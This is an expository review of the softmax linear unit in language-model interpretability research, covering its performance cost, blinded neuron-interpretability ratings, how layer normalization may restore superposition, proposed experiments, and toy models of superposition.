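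SoLU penalises superposition, but it also penalises a perfectly monosemantic layer when several features are present at once. In the first row of the four-neuron table, the two strong neurons each lose half their value, and this happens whether they share one feature or represent two different ones. If two features of strength 12 have a neuron each and occur together, each comes out at 5.94. With ten such features, each would come out at about a tenth of its strength. This situation is not rare, since a model with 30,000 features that each occur once in a thousand tokens would have about thirty of them present on a typical token.

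### SoLU and divisive normalization

The softmax weights are a special case of the divisive normalization that neuroscientists fit to visual cortex. Take the equation for a neuron's response, Rⱼ = γ·Dⱼⁿ / (σⁿ + Σₖ Dₖⁿ), set each driving input Dⱼ to exp(xⱼ), set γ and n to 1 and σ to 0, and the result is pⱼ. SoLU then multiplies this weight by the pre-activation. Term by term, the two compare as follows:

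| | Divisive normalization | SoLU |
|---|---|---|
| What enters the competition | A power of the input, Dⱼⁿ | An exponential, exp(xⱼ) |
| What multiplies the neuron's share | A constant, γ | The neuron's own pre-activation, xⱼ |
| Constant in the denominator | σⁿ | None |
| Pool | A group of neurons, possibly with unequal weights | Every neuron in the layer, equally |

Divisive normalization uses a power where SoLU uses an exponential, so the two respond differently when all the inputs grow by the same factor. Under divisive normalization, the ratio between two responses is (Dᵢ/Dⱼ)ⁿ, which stays the same if both inputs double. Under SoLU it is (xᵢ/xⱼ)·exp(xᵢ − xⱼ), which also depends on the difference between the inputs. For inputs of (2, 1), (4, 2) and (8, 4), divisive normalization with an exponent of 2 (about the average in visual cortex) gives a ratio of 4 every time, while SoLU gives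 5.4, 14.8 and 109. A cortical neuron pool therefore keeps roughly the same pattern of activity as contrast rises, while a SoLU layer moves towards winner-take-all. A network can strengthen this competition during training by scaling up its first weight matrix.

Because SoLU multiplies each neuron's softmax value by its input, a dominant neuron passes its input on almost unchanged, whereas γ caps the response of a cortical neuron. The SoLU neuron's output therefore still indicates how strongly the feature is present, as well as that it is the strongest.

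SoLU weights each neuron only relative to the others in its layer, because its denominator contains no constant. In cortical normalization, the constant σ in the denominator outweighs weak inputs and keeps those neurons' responses small. SoLU's softmax weights always add up to 1, even when every pre-activation in the layer is low. In a layer of four neurons, for example, pre-activations of −5 each become −1.25, whereas GELU would reduce them practically to zero.

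### What does it cost in performance?

In preliminary experiments by Elhage and colleagues, language models that used SoLU with no other changes performed like ordinary models 30 to 50 per cent smaller, and performance dropped more in larger models. The researchers point out that the superposition hypothesis predicts this result. The formula also suggests another possible explanation. SoLU shrinks a layer's output by amounts that vary widely from token to token, and it weakens features that occur together even when each has its own neuron. Either effect could hurt even a model without superposition.

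The fix was to add layer normalization directly after the activation function:

MLP(x) = LN(SoLU(xW₁))W₂

Elhage and colleagues added layer normalization after the softmax linear unit on the intuition that it would fix the scale of the activations and make training easier. They later suspected that part of the improvement came from superposition returning through small activations. They examine neuron activations before this normalization.

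With the extra step, SoLU no longer reduced performance. The researchers trained pairs of otherwise identical models, one with SoLU and one without, from a single layer up to 64 layers and about 50 billion parameters, with each size roughly four times the last. They then converted differences in test loss into differences in model size. Suppose ordinary models reach a loss of 2.3 with one billion parameters and 2.1 with two billion. A one-billion-parameter SoLU model with a loss of 2.1 would then count as performing like a model twice its size.

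On this scale, every SoLU model scored between 0.95 and 1.05, and the largest model scored 1.01. In most cases, this is a difference of about 0.01 nats (the unit of the loss) in either direction, on total losses between 1.6 and 3. There may be a slight trend in SoLU's favour at larger sizes, but Elhage and colleagues think the differences are more likely than not to be noise.

An average loss can hide weaknesses in particular areas, so they also ran seven sets of tasks:

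- LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage
- ARC and OpenBookQA, which consist of school science questions
- TriviaQA
- arithmetic
- MMLU, a collection of exam questions in many subjects
- HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a text

SoLU models seemed better at arithmetic and ordinary ones at TriviaQA. Most other results were similar, with no systematic pattern. The comparison is probably a little unfair to SoLU, because the training settings came from earlier work on the ordinary models and nobody had tuned them for the new function. The results are good evidence that SoLU needn't reduce performance at these sizes, but they come from one team and one family of models, which had some peculiarities, such as a mixture of dense and sparse attention in each layer.

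The softmax over the neurons also takes very little time compared with multiplying by the two large matrices, and with well-written GPU code it slowed training by less than 1 per cent.

In large models, the neurons of one MLP layer are divided among several chips, so a softmax over the full layer would require the chips to exchange data at every step. Elhage and colleagues instead had each chip compute the softmax and the layer normalization over its own neurons. This changes the unit's outputs. For the input (4, 0, 2, 0), using a softmax over all four neurons gives an output of 3.41 for the first and 0.23 for the third. If the first two neurons are on one chip and the last two on another, the outputs are 3.93 and 1.76, because the third neuron no longer shares a softmax with the larger first one. In informal experiments the split made no substantial difference to performance or interpretability,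 which suggests that the benefits don't depend on taking the softmax over the entire layer.

SoLU and GELU models that perform equally well can still work differently inside, and ordinary task scores do not easily reveal the differences. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) joined part of one model to part of another through a linear map and measured how much the loss increased. Feeding a SoLU model into a GELU model increased the loss more than the reverse, and two SoLU models fitted together better than two GELU models. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) still describes SoLU transformers as uncommon, even though they match the performance of GELU models and human raters found more interpretable neurons in them at most model sizes.

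SoLU can sharply reduce accuracy outside language models. Hollard and colleagues added SoLU with layer normalization to several small image classifiers and trained them mainly on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures. Designs based on MobileNetV2 and MobileNetV3 lost nearly 50 per cent of their accuracy, while one based on ConvNeXt lost about 1 per cent. They conclude that the MobileNet designs rely on interference between features and that ConvNeXt mostly does not. That may be right, but they inserted SoLU at the end of each block, on top of the existing activation functions, which is a more drastic change than replacing GELU inside an MLP layer. Adding SoLU also made the features of the MobileNetV3 design more aligned with one another, which is surprising because SoLU is meant to keep features apart.

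## Did the softmax linear unit make neurons easier to interpret?

With layer normalization added, models using SoLU predict text about as well as models using an ordinary activation function. The main evidence that SoLU also makes neurons easier to interpret is a blinded experiment by Elhage and colleagues on 660 neurons. Raters judged more SoLU neurons than ordinary ones to be interpretable, but they saw only the inputs that activated each neuron most, and the researchers later grew more pessimistic about this measure.

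### One or two minutes per neuron

Finding out what a neuron does can take a long time. The investigation of curve detectors in InceptionV1 took two papers and covered only a handful of neurons. To compare hundreds of neurons, Elhage and colleagues checked only whether each one suggested a plausible interpretation at first glance.

For each neuron, a rater saw about 20 text snippets, each a few paragraphs long, containing tokens on which the neuron fired strongly. Red highlighting marked where the neuron fired, and its shade showed how strongly. The neuron counted as interpretable if the rater could find, within one or two minutes, a single rule or category that explained at least 80 per cent of the strongest firings. The rule could be as narrow as the word "apple" or as broad as any phrase relating to music. A neuron with 17 out of 20 strong firings on phrases about music would qualify,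 whatever the other three were.

Raters judged 60 neurons from a SoLU model and 60 from its baseline at each of five sizes (1, 16, 24, 40 and 64 layers), for a total of 600. They judged another 60 from a 16-layer control model that had the extra layer normalization but not SoLU. The raters were among the paper's authors, which would be a serious problem if they had known which model each neuron came from, but they did not know this and saw the neurons in random order.

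### The results

In models with 1 to 40 layers, raters marked about 35 per cent of neurons as interpretable in the baseline models and 60 per cent in the SoLU models. In the 64-layer models, which had about 50 billion parameters, the figures were 33 and 42 per cent.

A rough 95 per cent interval shows how much of each gap could be luck in the choice of neurons. With shares p₁ and p₂ from samples of n₁ and n₂ neurons, the interval extends on either side of the gap by

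1.96·√(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

| Model size | Neurons per group | Baseline | SoLU | Gap in points | Rough 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 16, 24 and 40 layers, pooled | 240 | 35% | 60% | 25 | 16 to 34 |
| 64 layers | 60 | 33% | 42% | 9 | −8 to 26 |

Chance is unlikely to explain the gap in the smaller models. In the largest model, the gap is about five neurons out of 60, which is consistent with either no benefit or the full benefit seen in the smaller models. Elhage and colleagues describe a sharp transition around 50 billion parameters, but the gap's drop from 25 percentage points to 9 is uncertain by about 19 points either way, so the benefit may have shrunk less than it appears.

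If the benefit did shrink, one possible explanation is that neurons in larger models represent more sophisticated concepts, which a rater is less likely to identify in two minutes. This fits the researchers' informal impression of the 64-layer model, but it fits the baseline results less well. Harder concepts should also have made baseline neurons harder to identify, yet the baseline score barely changed. The researchers also suggest that something about deep models or their training may weaken SoLU's effect.

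The 16-layer control scored about halfway between the baseline and SoLU, so about half of the 25-point gain could come from the extra layer normalization instead of SoLU. The control is too imprecise to establish that split, because with 60 neurons in each group, a gap of 12 or 13 points has an uncertainty of about 17 points.

The intervals account only for the choice of neurons. They don't cover any change in a model's score from retraining it from a different random start, or the differences between raters, which were large. Two of the three raters found about 40 per cent of baseline neurons and 60 per cent of SoLU neurons interpretable, while the third found about 20 and 60 per cent. All three favoured SoLU, but three raters are too few to predict what another would find.

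When the team discussed the results after unblinding, the third rater seemed to have applied a stricter standard and been less willing to ignore small activations. Elhage and colleagues suggest that SoLU's advantage may be larger under a stricter definition of interpretability, though they hesitate to infer much from this. A less favourable reading is that SoLU scored better with this rater because it shrinks small activations before the rater sees them, whether or not its neurons detect fewer things. A generally stricter standard should have lowered both scores, but only the baseline's fell.

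### Base64, "die" and stragglers

Elhage and colleagues also explored the SoLU models without a fixed procedure. They did not systematically compare their findings with those from ordinary models, but say they had been unable to make most of them before they had SoLU. The difference seemed especially large in early layers, where they had made almost no progress with ordinary models despite significant effort.

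Their best-supported example is a neuron in a one-layer model that appears to fire on base64 text. In such a model, the MLP layer's output goes almost directly to the final matrix, which gives every possible next token a score. Leaving aside complications from layer normalization, a neuron with activation a changes the score of token t by

a·(w · uₜ)

where w is the neuron's row in the second MLP matrix, uₜ is the vector for token t in the final matrix, and the dot stands for multiplying the two vectors coordinate by coordinate and adding up the results. The researchers could therefore read the neuron's whole effect from its weights. The base64 neuron raises the scores of mixed-case fragments that rarely occur in words and lowers those of common English words. This fits the rule that more base64 usually follows base64. The check is stronger evidence than a rater's glance because it doesn't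 depend on the snippets that suggested the interpretation in the first place. It shows what the neuron does when it fires, however, and leaves open whether anything besides base64 makes it fire.

In larger models, the neurons seemed to do different things at different depths. Many early ones assemble tokens into meaningful units. One fires on "ing" when it completes "Trend|ing", where the bar marks the break between tokens. Three others fire on "die" in German, Dutch and Afrikaans respectively, and none fires on the English word. Others distinguish between uses of "<" in Python code, chat logs and web markup.

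Late neurons often do the reverse, turning a predicted word back into tokens. One fires on "st" and makes "rag" more likely, as in "st|rag|glers", and another fires on "n" and makes "app" more likely, as in "n|app|ies". Middle layers contain more abstract neurons, including one that appears to fire on numbers only when they count people. Other neurons are odder, such as one that seems to help the model read columns in plain-text tables.

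Some neurons in small models seemed to split into several in larger ones. A neuron for hexadecimal (base-16 notation) became separate neurons for particular hexadecimal characters, such as "3". Similarly, a neuron for tokens that look English but are German in context became neurons for specific German words, such as "die". If splitting is common, whether a neuron represents a single feature depends on how finely the observer divides features. The hexadecimal neuron is monosemantic if hexadecimal counts as one feature, but less clearly so if each character counts as its own feature.

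Elhage and colleagues call this part of their work exploratory and are not highly confident in most of these interpretations. The catalogue shows that many SoLU neurons have patterns a person can describe, and it suggests what later researchers could look for at each depth. It cannot show how common such neurons are, since the researchers chose which ones to describe.

### What the top examples leave out

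The rater sees a snippet only if the neuron fires strongly somewhere in it. Suppose a neuron fires at strength 10 on phrases about music and at strength 2 on legal citations, addresses and recipes. Its top 20 snippets could all be about music, and it would pass easily, although it responds to four unrelated things. If it fires weakly much more often than strongly, most of its activity could be unrelated to music. The experiment is therefore better evidence that SoLU neurons react strongly to one thing than that they react only to that thing.

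SoLU also affects which snippets activate a neuron most strongly. Take a layer of 3,072 neurons in which one neuron has a pre-activation of 10 and the rest are at zero. SoLU gives that neuron an output of about 8.8. If another neuron in the layer is at 12, the first neuron's output falls to about 1.2, while GELU would give 10 in both cases. A GELU neuron's top examples are the snippets with the highest pre-activations, but a SoLU neuron's top examples also depend on the pre-activations of the other neurons in the layer. So if a neuron detects both music and citations, and citations always excite some other neuron more, citations may never appear among its top examples. To some extent this is what SoLU is meant to do, since the next matrix also receives a weaker signal for citations. But weak signals still reach that matrix, after a layer normalization that can enlarge them, and the raters'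 test did not count them.

Raters also saw few cases that fit the proposed rule but did not make the neuron fire, because these appeared only if they happened to be in the same snippet as a firing. A neuron that fires on "apple" only in recipes could therefore pass as a neuron for "apple" in general. That description would be too broad, but the neuron may still respond to only one feature, so this problem probably matters less for counting monosemantic neurons than the missing weak activations do.

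The choice of text matters too. *Neuron to Graph* recounts that Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues warned in 2021 of an "interpretability illusion", in which a neuron shows one consistent pattern in one dataset and a different one in another. The paper also describes a neuron in a SoLU model that fires on a wide variety of apparently unrelated tokens, provided they are part of a repeating sequence. A hurried rater could easily miss this single rule and mark the neuron as uninterpretable.

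Elhage and colleagues acknowledged that a quick look would produce errors in both directions, but expected its results to correlate with those of closer investigation. After publication, they added a note saying they had become more pessimistic about the metric. They had hoped that neurons that are monosemantic when firing strongly would tend to be monosemantic in general, but further experiments made them doubt this, at least once someone optimises for strong activations to be monosemantic. They now think the metric is probably a poor guide for architecture experiments if the goal is a monosemantic model, and their later work examines the full range of activations.

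That qualification about optimising matters especially for SoLU. Nothing in an ordinary model's design specifically makes strong activations look cleaner than weak ones, so the strong ones might be a fair sample of the neuron's behaviour. SoLU amplifies strong activations relative to weak ones, so they are least representative in the model the experiment was meant to assess. The 25-point gain is probably real for strong activations, but it does not show that 60 per cent of SoLU neurons are monosemantic.

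### What other researchers did with SoLU models

Neel Nanda, who co-wrote the SoLU paper and had since left Anthropic, trained small SoLU and GELU models and released them publicly. He also built Neuroscope, a website that shows the 20 texts that most activate each neuron in a range of models. This let anyone browse neurons much as the raters had, though it too left out weak activations. Neuroscope's data later went into Neuronpedia, a platform started in the summer of 2023 for studying the insides of models, according to Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream*.

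*Neuron to Graph*, which Nanda also co-wrote, replaced the rater's judgement with an automatic test. It used an open SoLU model with 18,432 neurons in six layers of 3,072. For each neuron, the method took ten of the 20 Neuroscope texts and found the token with the highest activation in each. It removed as much of the preceding text as it could while keeping at least half the activation, then blanked out the remaining tokens one at a time to see which mattered. A second language model suggested substitutes for those tokens, and the method kept those that still activated the neuron. It combined the results into a graph of tokens and contexts that should activate the neuron.

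The researchers then used each graph to predict firings in the other ten texts, counting a neuron as firing when its activation exceeded half its maximum. Precision is the share of predicted firings that were real, recall is the share of real firings that the graph predicted, and F1 combines the two into one score. The last column gives the F1 of a simpler method that lists the tokens on which the neuron previously fired and ignores their context.

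| Layer | Precision | Recall | F1 | F1 of token list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (first) | 0.67 | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.53 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0.39 | 0.66 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| 5 (last) | 0.38 | 0.68 | 0.37 | 0.27 |

The early layers are fairly predictable from a few tokens and their context, which agrees with what Elhage and colleagues found by exploring. Predictability declines with depth, but that doesn't necessarily mean later neurons are more polysemantic. The graphs match exact tokens, so they do badly on a neuron for an abstract concept that many different words can express. The test also covers only strong firings in texts from the top 20, so it can't address the main objection to the human ratings. The researchers didn't run it on a GELU model, so we can't tell how much of the predictability in early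 layers is due to SoLU.

The graphs show that some SoLU neurons respond to several meanings even when they fire strongly. One neuron's graph has three disconnected parts, for variations on the Dutch phrase "de betrokken", the English "a fun, over the top" and the Swedish "kollegers berättigade". The researchers also found 60 pairs of neurons with nearly the same graph, including two neurons in different layers whose graphs were identical. They suggest that superposition may have spread one feature over several neurons. Alternatively, the model may have learned duplicates of important features because it was trained with dropout, which switches off random neurons.

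Nanda's small models would allow an unusually well-controlled repeat of the original comparison, because the SoLU and GELU versions started from the same weights and were trained on the same data in the same order. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a community tracker of research questions that Nanda posed, lists this comparison as problem 4.37, with the easiest difficulty grade. Problem 4.41 asks for the same analysis of GELU and ReLU. A March 2026 copy of the tracker lists no completed work for either problem.

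However, volunteers fill in the tracker, and it is incomplete. It lists no work on problem 4.39, which is about whether layer normalization lets superposition through in SoLU models, although Bagiński, Xiang and colleagues (2023) studied that question in *Preliminary Steps Toward Investigating the “Smearing” Hypothesis for Layer Normalizing*. In a one-layer model, they found no compelling evidence that it does. They warn that their unreviewed hackathon report may contain errors, and they did not measure how many neurons are interpretable.

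The closest thing to an independent comparison is *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, which joined parts of Nanda's three- and four-layer SoLU and GELU models. The researchers conjecture that SoLU effectively reduces the capacity of the hidden layers. That would be consistent with SoLU discouraging superposition, but they did not examine individual neurons.

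Later papers often repeat the claim that SoLU makes monosemantic neurons more common. *Neuron to Graph* gives it as a reason for choosing a SoLU model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, also repeats it but adds that many of the neurons SoLU suppresses remain polysemantic. Both rely on Elhage and colleagues, so their agreement adds no new evidence. A replication would take little labour, since one rater spending one or two minutes per neuron could rate 660 neurons in 11 to 22 hours. Showing the rater weak activations as well as strong ones would address the main weakness of the original study.

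## How does layer normalization let superposition back in?

Adding layer normalization after the activation function restored the performance lost by using SoLU alone. Elhage and colleagues suspect this is partly because normalization undoes SoLU's penalty on features spread over many neurons.

### The softmax denominator cancels

Write a for the vector that SoLU produces, μ for its mean and σ for its standard deviation. If every value is c times as large, for some positive number c, then so are the mean and the standard deviation, and

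(c·aᵢ − c·μ) / (c·σ) = (aᵢ − μ) / σ

The factor c drops out. In SoLU, neuron i has the value xᵢ·exp(xᵢ)/Z, where Z is the sum of the exponentials over the layer. Every neuron has the same Z, so dividing by it just scales the whole vector, and layer normalization cancels the scaling:

LN(SoLU(x)) = LN(x·exp(x))

A model with the activation function x·exp(x) and no softmax at all would therefore make the same predictions. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could train that model and switch to SoLU afterwards, leaving aside numerical problems. (These could be real, since x·exp(x) is already about two million at a pre-activation of 12.)

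In SoLU, a strong neuron reduces the values of the others through Z, but layer normalization reverses this reduction, so the lateral inhibition has no effect on the rest of the network. The steepness of x·exp(x) still has an effect, and normalization adds a second kind of competition, because one very large value raises σ and so shrinks the other values.

The identity leaves out a small constant, ε. The usual formula, given in *NormFormer* (Shleifer, Weston and Ott, 2021), divides by √(σ² + ε) to avoid dividing by zero, so the scale cancels only while σ² is much larger than ε. The learned gains and biases don't affect the cancellation because they act after the division and are the same for every token. A large gain can amplify a neuron's small activations, but larger weights in the next matrix could do the same.

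### What an observer sees and what the next matrix receives

In a layer of four neurons, SoLU turns the pre-activations (1, 0, 1, 0) into about (0.37, 0, 0.37, 0), and (4, 0, 4, 0) into about (1.96, 0, 1.96, 0). The first output is about a fifth as large as the second, but layer normalization with gains of 1, biases of 0 and no constant added to the variance turns both into (1, −1, 1, −1). A feature that looks faint on a chart of activations therefore reaches the next matrix at full strength.

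The effect is larger in a layer of 3,072 neurons. The table shows a feature of length 12 spread evenly over different numbers of neurons, with the rest at zero. The last column uses ε = 0.00001, a common default.

| Neurons sharing the feature | Length after SoLU | After normalization, no constant | After normalization, with constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.78 | 55.4 | 55.4 |
| 2 | 4.56 | 55.4 | 55.4 |
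| 4 | 1.03 | 55.4 | 54.6 |
| 16 | 0.07 | 55.4 | 20.9 |

SoLU makes the concentrated version 165 times as long as the one spread over sixteen neurons. After normalization they are equally long, or differ by a factor of 2.7 if the constant is included. So the constant preserves only a little of the penalty on very faint vectors. In a trained layer the other neurons would not be at exactly zero, and normalization would enlarge their values too.

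### Two tiers of features

SoLU with layer normalization still gives a network a reason to concentrate features, because features can occur together, unlike in the example, where only one is present. Suppose the feature spread over sixteen neurons occurs together with another feature that has its own neuron, at a pre-activation of 12. When the spread feature occurs alone (and without the constant), each of its sixteen neurons ends up 13.9 above the silent ones. When the strong neuron is also active, each ends up only 0.002 above them, because the strong neuron now determines the standard deviation for the whole layer.

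Elhage and colleagues therefore suggest that the network has something like two tiers of features. Features in the first tier align with neurons and dominate the layer whenever any of them is present. Features in the second tier are spread over many small activations and have a large effect only when no neuron-aligned feature is present. This would explain how neurons could become easier to interpret while superposition continued. It would also make the spread features harder to study than in an ordinary model, because they appear in SoLU's output only as near-zero values.

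The hypothesis leaves open which features end up in which tier. The superposition account suggests that especially important features would get their own neurons, but Elhage and colleagues did not test this.

In the larger models, each chip normalizes its own share of the neurons, so a strong neuron suppresses only the others on its chip. Suppose four neurons have pre-activations (4, 0, 2, 0). If one normalization covers all four, the third neuron ends up only 0.16 above the inactive ones. If the first two neurons are on one chip and the last two on another, each pair becomes (1, −1), and the third neuron is as strong as the first. Two neurons per chip is an extreme case, but in a real model, a feature spread across neurons could likewise come through at full strength on any chip that has no strong neuron at that moment.

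### The "left" and "right" neuron

To look for the second tier, Elhage and colleagues collected text examples at many levels of a neuron's activation, not only the highest, and compared the levels before and after normalization. Their strong impression was that neurons that had seemed interpretable fired on many more unrelated things after normalization, particularly when they fired weakly.

One of the researchers then tried to measure this on a single neuron, which responds to the words "left" and "right", especially where they specify a body part. He sorted about a thousand examples from before and after normalization by whether they fit that description. At low activations, unrelated examples were much more common after normalization. The team calls the test informal, and he knew whether each example came from before or after normalization, but they believe the effect is real because it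 was so striking.

The effect is probably real, since the arithmetic almost guarantees something like it. Ignoring means, a neuron value of 0.1 on a token where σ is 0.2 normalizes to 0.5, while a value of 0.01 on a token where σ is 0.002 normalizes to 5. The first value is ten times the second before normalization and a tenth of it afterwards. Normalization therefore moves examples from tokens with small σ up the ranking, and those are mostly tokens where the neuron's main feature is absent.

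But this would happen whether the small values carried features or were meaningless leftovers. The test therefore shows that the neuron's output to the next matrix is less clean than its SoLU activation, but not that the network uses the unrelated part. It also covered only one neuron, chosen because it looked interpretable, and did not compare it with a neuron from an ordinary model.

Given this result, the blinded ratings of SoLU neurons might have been lower if the raters had seen the values after normalization.

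### Does the recovery show that the network needs superposition?

Elhage and colleagues take the recovery in performance as the first real evidence for superposition over other explanations of polysemantic neurons, though they call it "circumstantial". They reason that performance fell when SoLU made superposition harder and recovered when layer normalization made it easier again.

However, normalization may simply have fixed the scale of the activations and made training easier, as the team originally intended. The magnitude of SoLU's output vector varies enormously from token to token. The gradient for a weight in the second matrix is proportional to the activation it multiplies, so without normalization, tokens with tiny activations would hardly train that matrix.

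The same normalization also helps models without SoLU. Shleifer and colleagues made several additions to a 125-million-parameter language model, including a layer normalization in the same position, after the GELU step. Together, the additions lowered perplexity from 16.37 to 15.88, and removing only this normalization raised it to 16.14. GELU hardly penalises spread-out features, so letting them back in can't explain the gain. Shleifer and colleagues attribute the benefit of their design to a better balance between the training signals in early and late layers.

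That gain can be compared with SoLU's deficit. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so going from 16.14 to 15.88 lowers the loss by about 0.016 nats. In Elhage and colleagues' models, a 5 per cent difference in size corresponded to about 0.01 nats, which puts plain SoLU's size deficit of 30 to 50 per cent at about 0.07 to 0.14 nats. The benefit seen with GELU would then account for between a tenth and a quarter of the recovery. This is only a rough guide, since the two teams used different data and model sizes. Normalization may also help SoLU much more than GELU because SoLU's scale is unstable. Still, a generic training benefit of the size seen with GELU is probably too small to explain the whole recovery.

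Another possible explanation for why normalization helps does not involve superposition. SoLU also weakens features that have their own neurons when they occur together. If ten such features of strength 12 are present in the wide layer, SoLU reduces each to 1.2, a loss of about 90 per cent. After normalization, each has a strength of 17.5, compared with 55.4 for one that occurs alone, so the loss is 68 per cent. Normalization would therefore help even a perfectly monosemantic layer.

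The inference seems to have a serious weakness. The superposition hypothesis predicts the recovery, but one could have predicted an improvement from the formula alone.

### Experiments that could separate the explanations

A first step would be to train GELU and SoLU models with and without the extra normalization and compare all four losses. If normalization lowered the loss of both by the same amount, the recovery would not depend on SoLU. Elhage and colleagues trained a 16-layer model with the normalization and no SoLU, but used it to compare neurons. Their comparison of losses covers only ordinary and SoLU models.

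The next step would be to replace the normalization in a SoLU model with division by one fixed number per layer, such as the average σ. This corrects the overall scale without enlarging tokens with small activations more than others. If performance still recovered, the network would not need features spread across neurons to be scaled back up separately for each token.

One could test whether superposition returns by taking a trained SoLU model and deleting every activation below a threshold such as 0.1 before normalization, keeping the original σ so that nothing else changes. In the wide-layer examples, the ten features with their own neurons would remain, at 1.2 each, while the feature spread over sixteen neurons, at 0.018 each, would be deleted. A large rise in the loss would show that the network depends on its small activations, which is the central claim here.

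Nobody seems to have published this full set of comparisons. The nearest attempt is the hackathon report by Bagiński and colleagues, who followed suggestions in Neel Nanda's list of open problems, *200 COP in MI*. In a one-layer SoLU model, they took the lowest 10 per cent of activations before normalization, deleted the corresponding values after it, and measured the change in loss. They looked for a cluster of small activations that mattered a lot and found none. They also looked for tokens where the layer as a whole mattered but no single neuron stood out. Normalization did not enlarge activations on those tokens more than on random ones.

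The second result is some evidence against the hypothesis, because rescaling should matter most on those tokens. The first result is weaker evidence, because if a feature is spread over hundreds of neurons, each one contributes little, and a plot of individual activations might show nothing unusual. Bagiński and colleagues ask whether they missed evidence of smuggled features in their experiments, and they regard the question as unresolved.

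*Learned Features in Language Models*, a list of research problems, proposes the easier check of plotting the distributions of the softmax denominator and the normalization's scale across tokens. Two humps would suggest that tokens divide into those with a dominant neuron and those without. A single smooth hump would be evidence against a sharp division, though the network could still be using its small activations.

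Even with layer normalization, SoLU cut the accuracy of Hollard and colleagues' MobileNet image classifiers by nearly half. The loss was only 17 per cent when the researchers also replaced the batch normalization inside the MobileNet blocks (which uses statistics from many images at once) with layer normalization. They think batch normalization amplifies interference between features. Since the accuracy loss from SoLU depends heavily on the other normalization steps in a network, it is risky to treat that loss as a measure of superposition.

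SoLU may not prevent superposition even without normalization after it. *The Effect of Activation Functions On Superposition in Toy Models* reports superposition in small synthetic networks with plain SoLU, regardless of how rare the features were. Those networks apply SoLU to their final output instead of a hidden layer, so the results may not fully apply to transformers.

### Is a partly interpretable model worse than an opaque one?

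The most worrying implication, which Elhage and colleagues point out, is that someone who looked only at SoLU activations could easily miss the features spread across neurons and believe that they understood everything in the layer. This mistake is less likely with an ordinary model, where the polysemanticity is obvious.

*Interpretability isn't free* quotes a LessWrong comment that it attributes to the pseudonymous writer Gwern: "The only thing more dangerous than an uninterpretable model is an 'interpretable' model." Gwern asks whether interpretability methods in general encourage networks to look simple on the surface while hiding their real computation. He compares this with CycleGAN, an image-translation system that learned to hide information about the original picture in its output.

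The comparison with CycleGAN is a little unfair to SoLU. CycleGAN's training rewarded it for reconstructing the original picture, so hiding information directly improved its score, but nothing in a SoLU model's training rewards it for looking simple to people. The small activations are hard to see because researchers look at the layer before normalization, and they could also look after it. The danger would be greater if developers started choosing between architectures by how clean the strongest activations looked, because they would be selecting for that appearance without checking the smaller activations.

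*Interpretability isn't free* argues that equal performance should have been a warning sign. If a network benefits from representing more concepts than it has neurons, it can't perform as well at the same size with only one meaning per neuron. Adding neurons won't solve the problem, according to the essay, because a network can always find finer distinctions that reduce its loss slightly. This argument assumes the superposition hypothesis, so it isn't evidence for it. The essay acknowledges that its model is informal, and a footnote allows that clearer internal structure might help training enough to offset the lost performance.

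Elhage and colleagues reply that they are still better off, because they understand many more features than before. That seems right for researchers who want to find out what kinds of features exist. It is a weaker answer for anyone who wants to certify that a model contains nothing dangerous, because they can understand many features and still know little about the ones they can't see. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* lists false confidence from partial understanding among the risks of interpretability research. A SoLU model could reduce that risk if its users also measured how much of the model's performance depends on the small activations.

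## How does the choice of activation function change superposition in toy models?

Nobody has a list of the true features in a language model, so it is hard to tell whether a new activation function removed superposition or just moved it somewhere less visible. Toy models avoid this problem because they are small networks trained on synthetic data whose features the researchers choose.

### Two features in one number

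Elhage and colleagues built the best-known of these models for *Toy Models of Superposition*. Its input x is a list of n features, each of which is zero on most inputs and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The model compresses the list into m numbers, with m smaller than n, and then tries to rebuild it:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Each column of the matrix W is the direction in which the model stores one feature. Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns swapped, so the model reads each feature back along the same direction. The loss is the sum of the squared errors, each multiplied by the importance of its feature.

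The smallest interesting case stores two features in a single number, h. With W = (1, −1), the first feature increases h and the second decreases it. If the first feature has strength 0.8 and the second is absent, then h = 0.8 and the values before ReLU are (0.8, −0.8). ReLU sets the negative value to zero, so the output (0.8, 0) matches the input exactly. If only the second feature is present, at 0.6, then h = −0.6 and the output (0, 0.6) is also exact. A linear output would return (0.8, −0.8) in the first case, giving the absent second feature a value of −0.8.

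The arrangement fails when both features are present, because they cancel. Strengths of 0.8 and 0.6 give h = 0.2 and an output of (0.2, 0), and two equal strengths give an output of (0, 0).

Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how often the features occur. The table gives the average loss for two equally important, independent features. The biases are zero in the ReLU output column and optimal in the other two.

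| Inputs containing each feature | Drop the second feature | Opposite directions, linear output | Opposite directions, ReLU output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.083 | 0.167 | 0.333 |
| 50% | 0.104 | 0.208 | 0.083 |
| 10% | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.003 |
| 1% | 0.0033 | 0.0066 | 0.00003 |

With ReLU, storing two features in one dimension gives a lower error than dropping one of them if each feature occurs in fewer than about 57 per cent of inputs. For rare features, the error is a hundred times lower. With a linear output, sharing the dimension gives twice the error of dropping a feature, however often the features occur. Shrinking the weights to (0.71, −0.71) makes the linear version match dropping a feature, but no weights do better. As Elhage and colleagues explain, a linear model never gains from representing more features than it has dimensions.

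Trained models behave much as the arithmetic suggests. Elhage and colleagues trained a model to represent five features of varying importance in two dimensions. When every feature was always present, the model kept only the two most important. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, it stored four as two opposite pairs, and at 90 per cent it stored all five as a pentagon. In a regular pentagon, a feature at full strength adds −0.81 to the values for the two features across from it, which ReLU removes without needing a bias, and 0.31 to the values for its two neighbours. Removing the 0.31 requires a negative bias, and the weights must then be longer to compensate.

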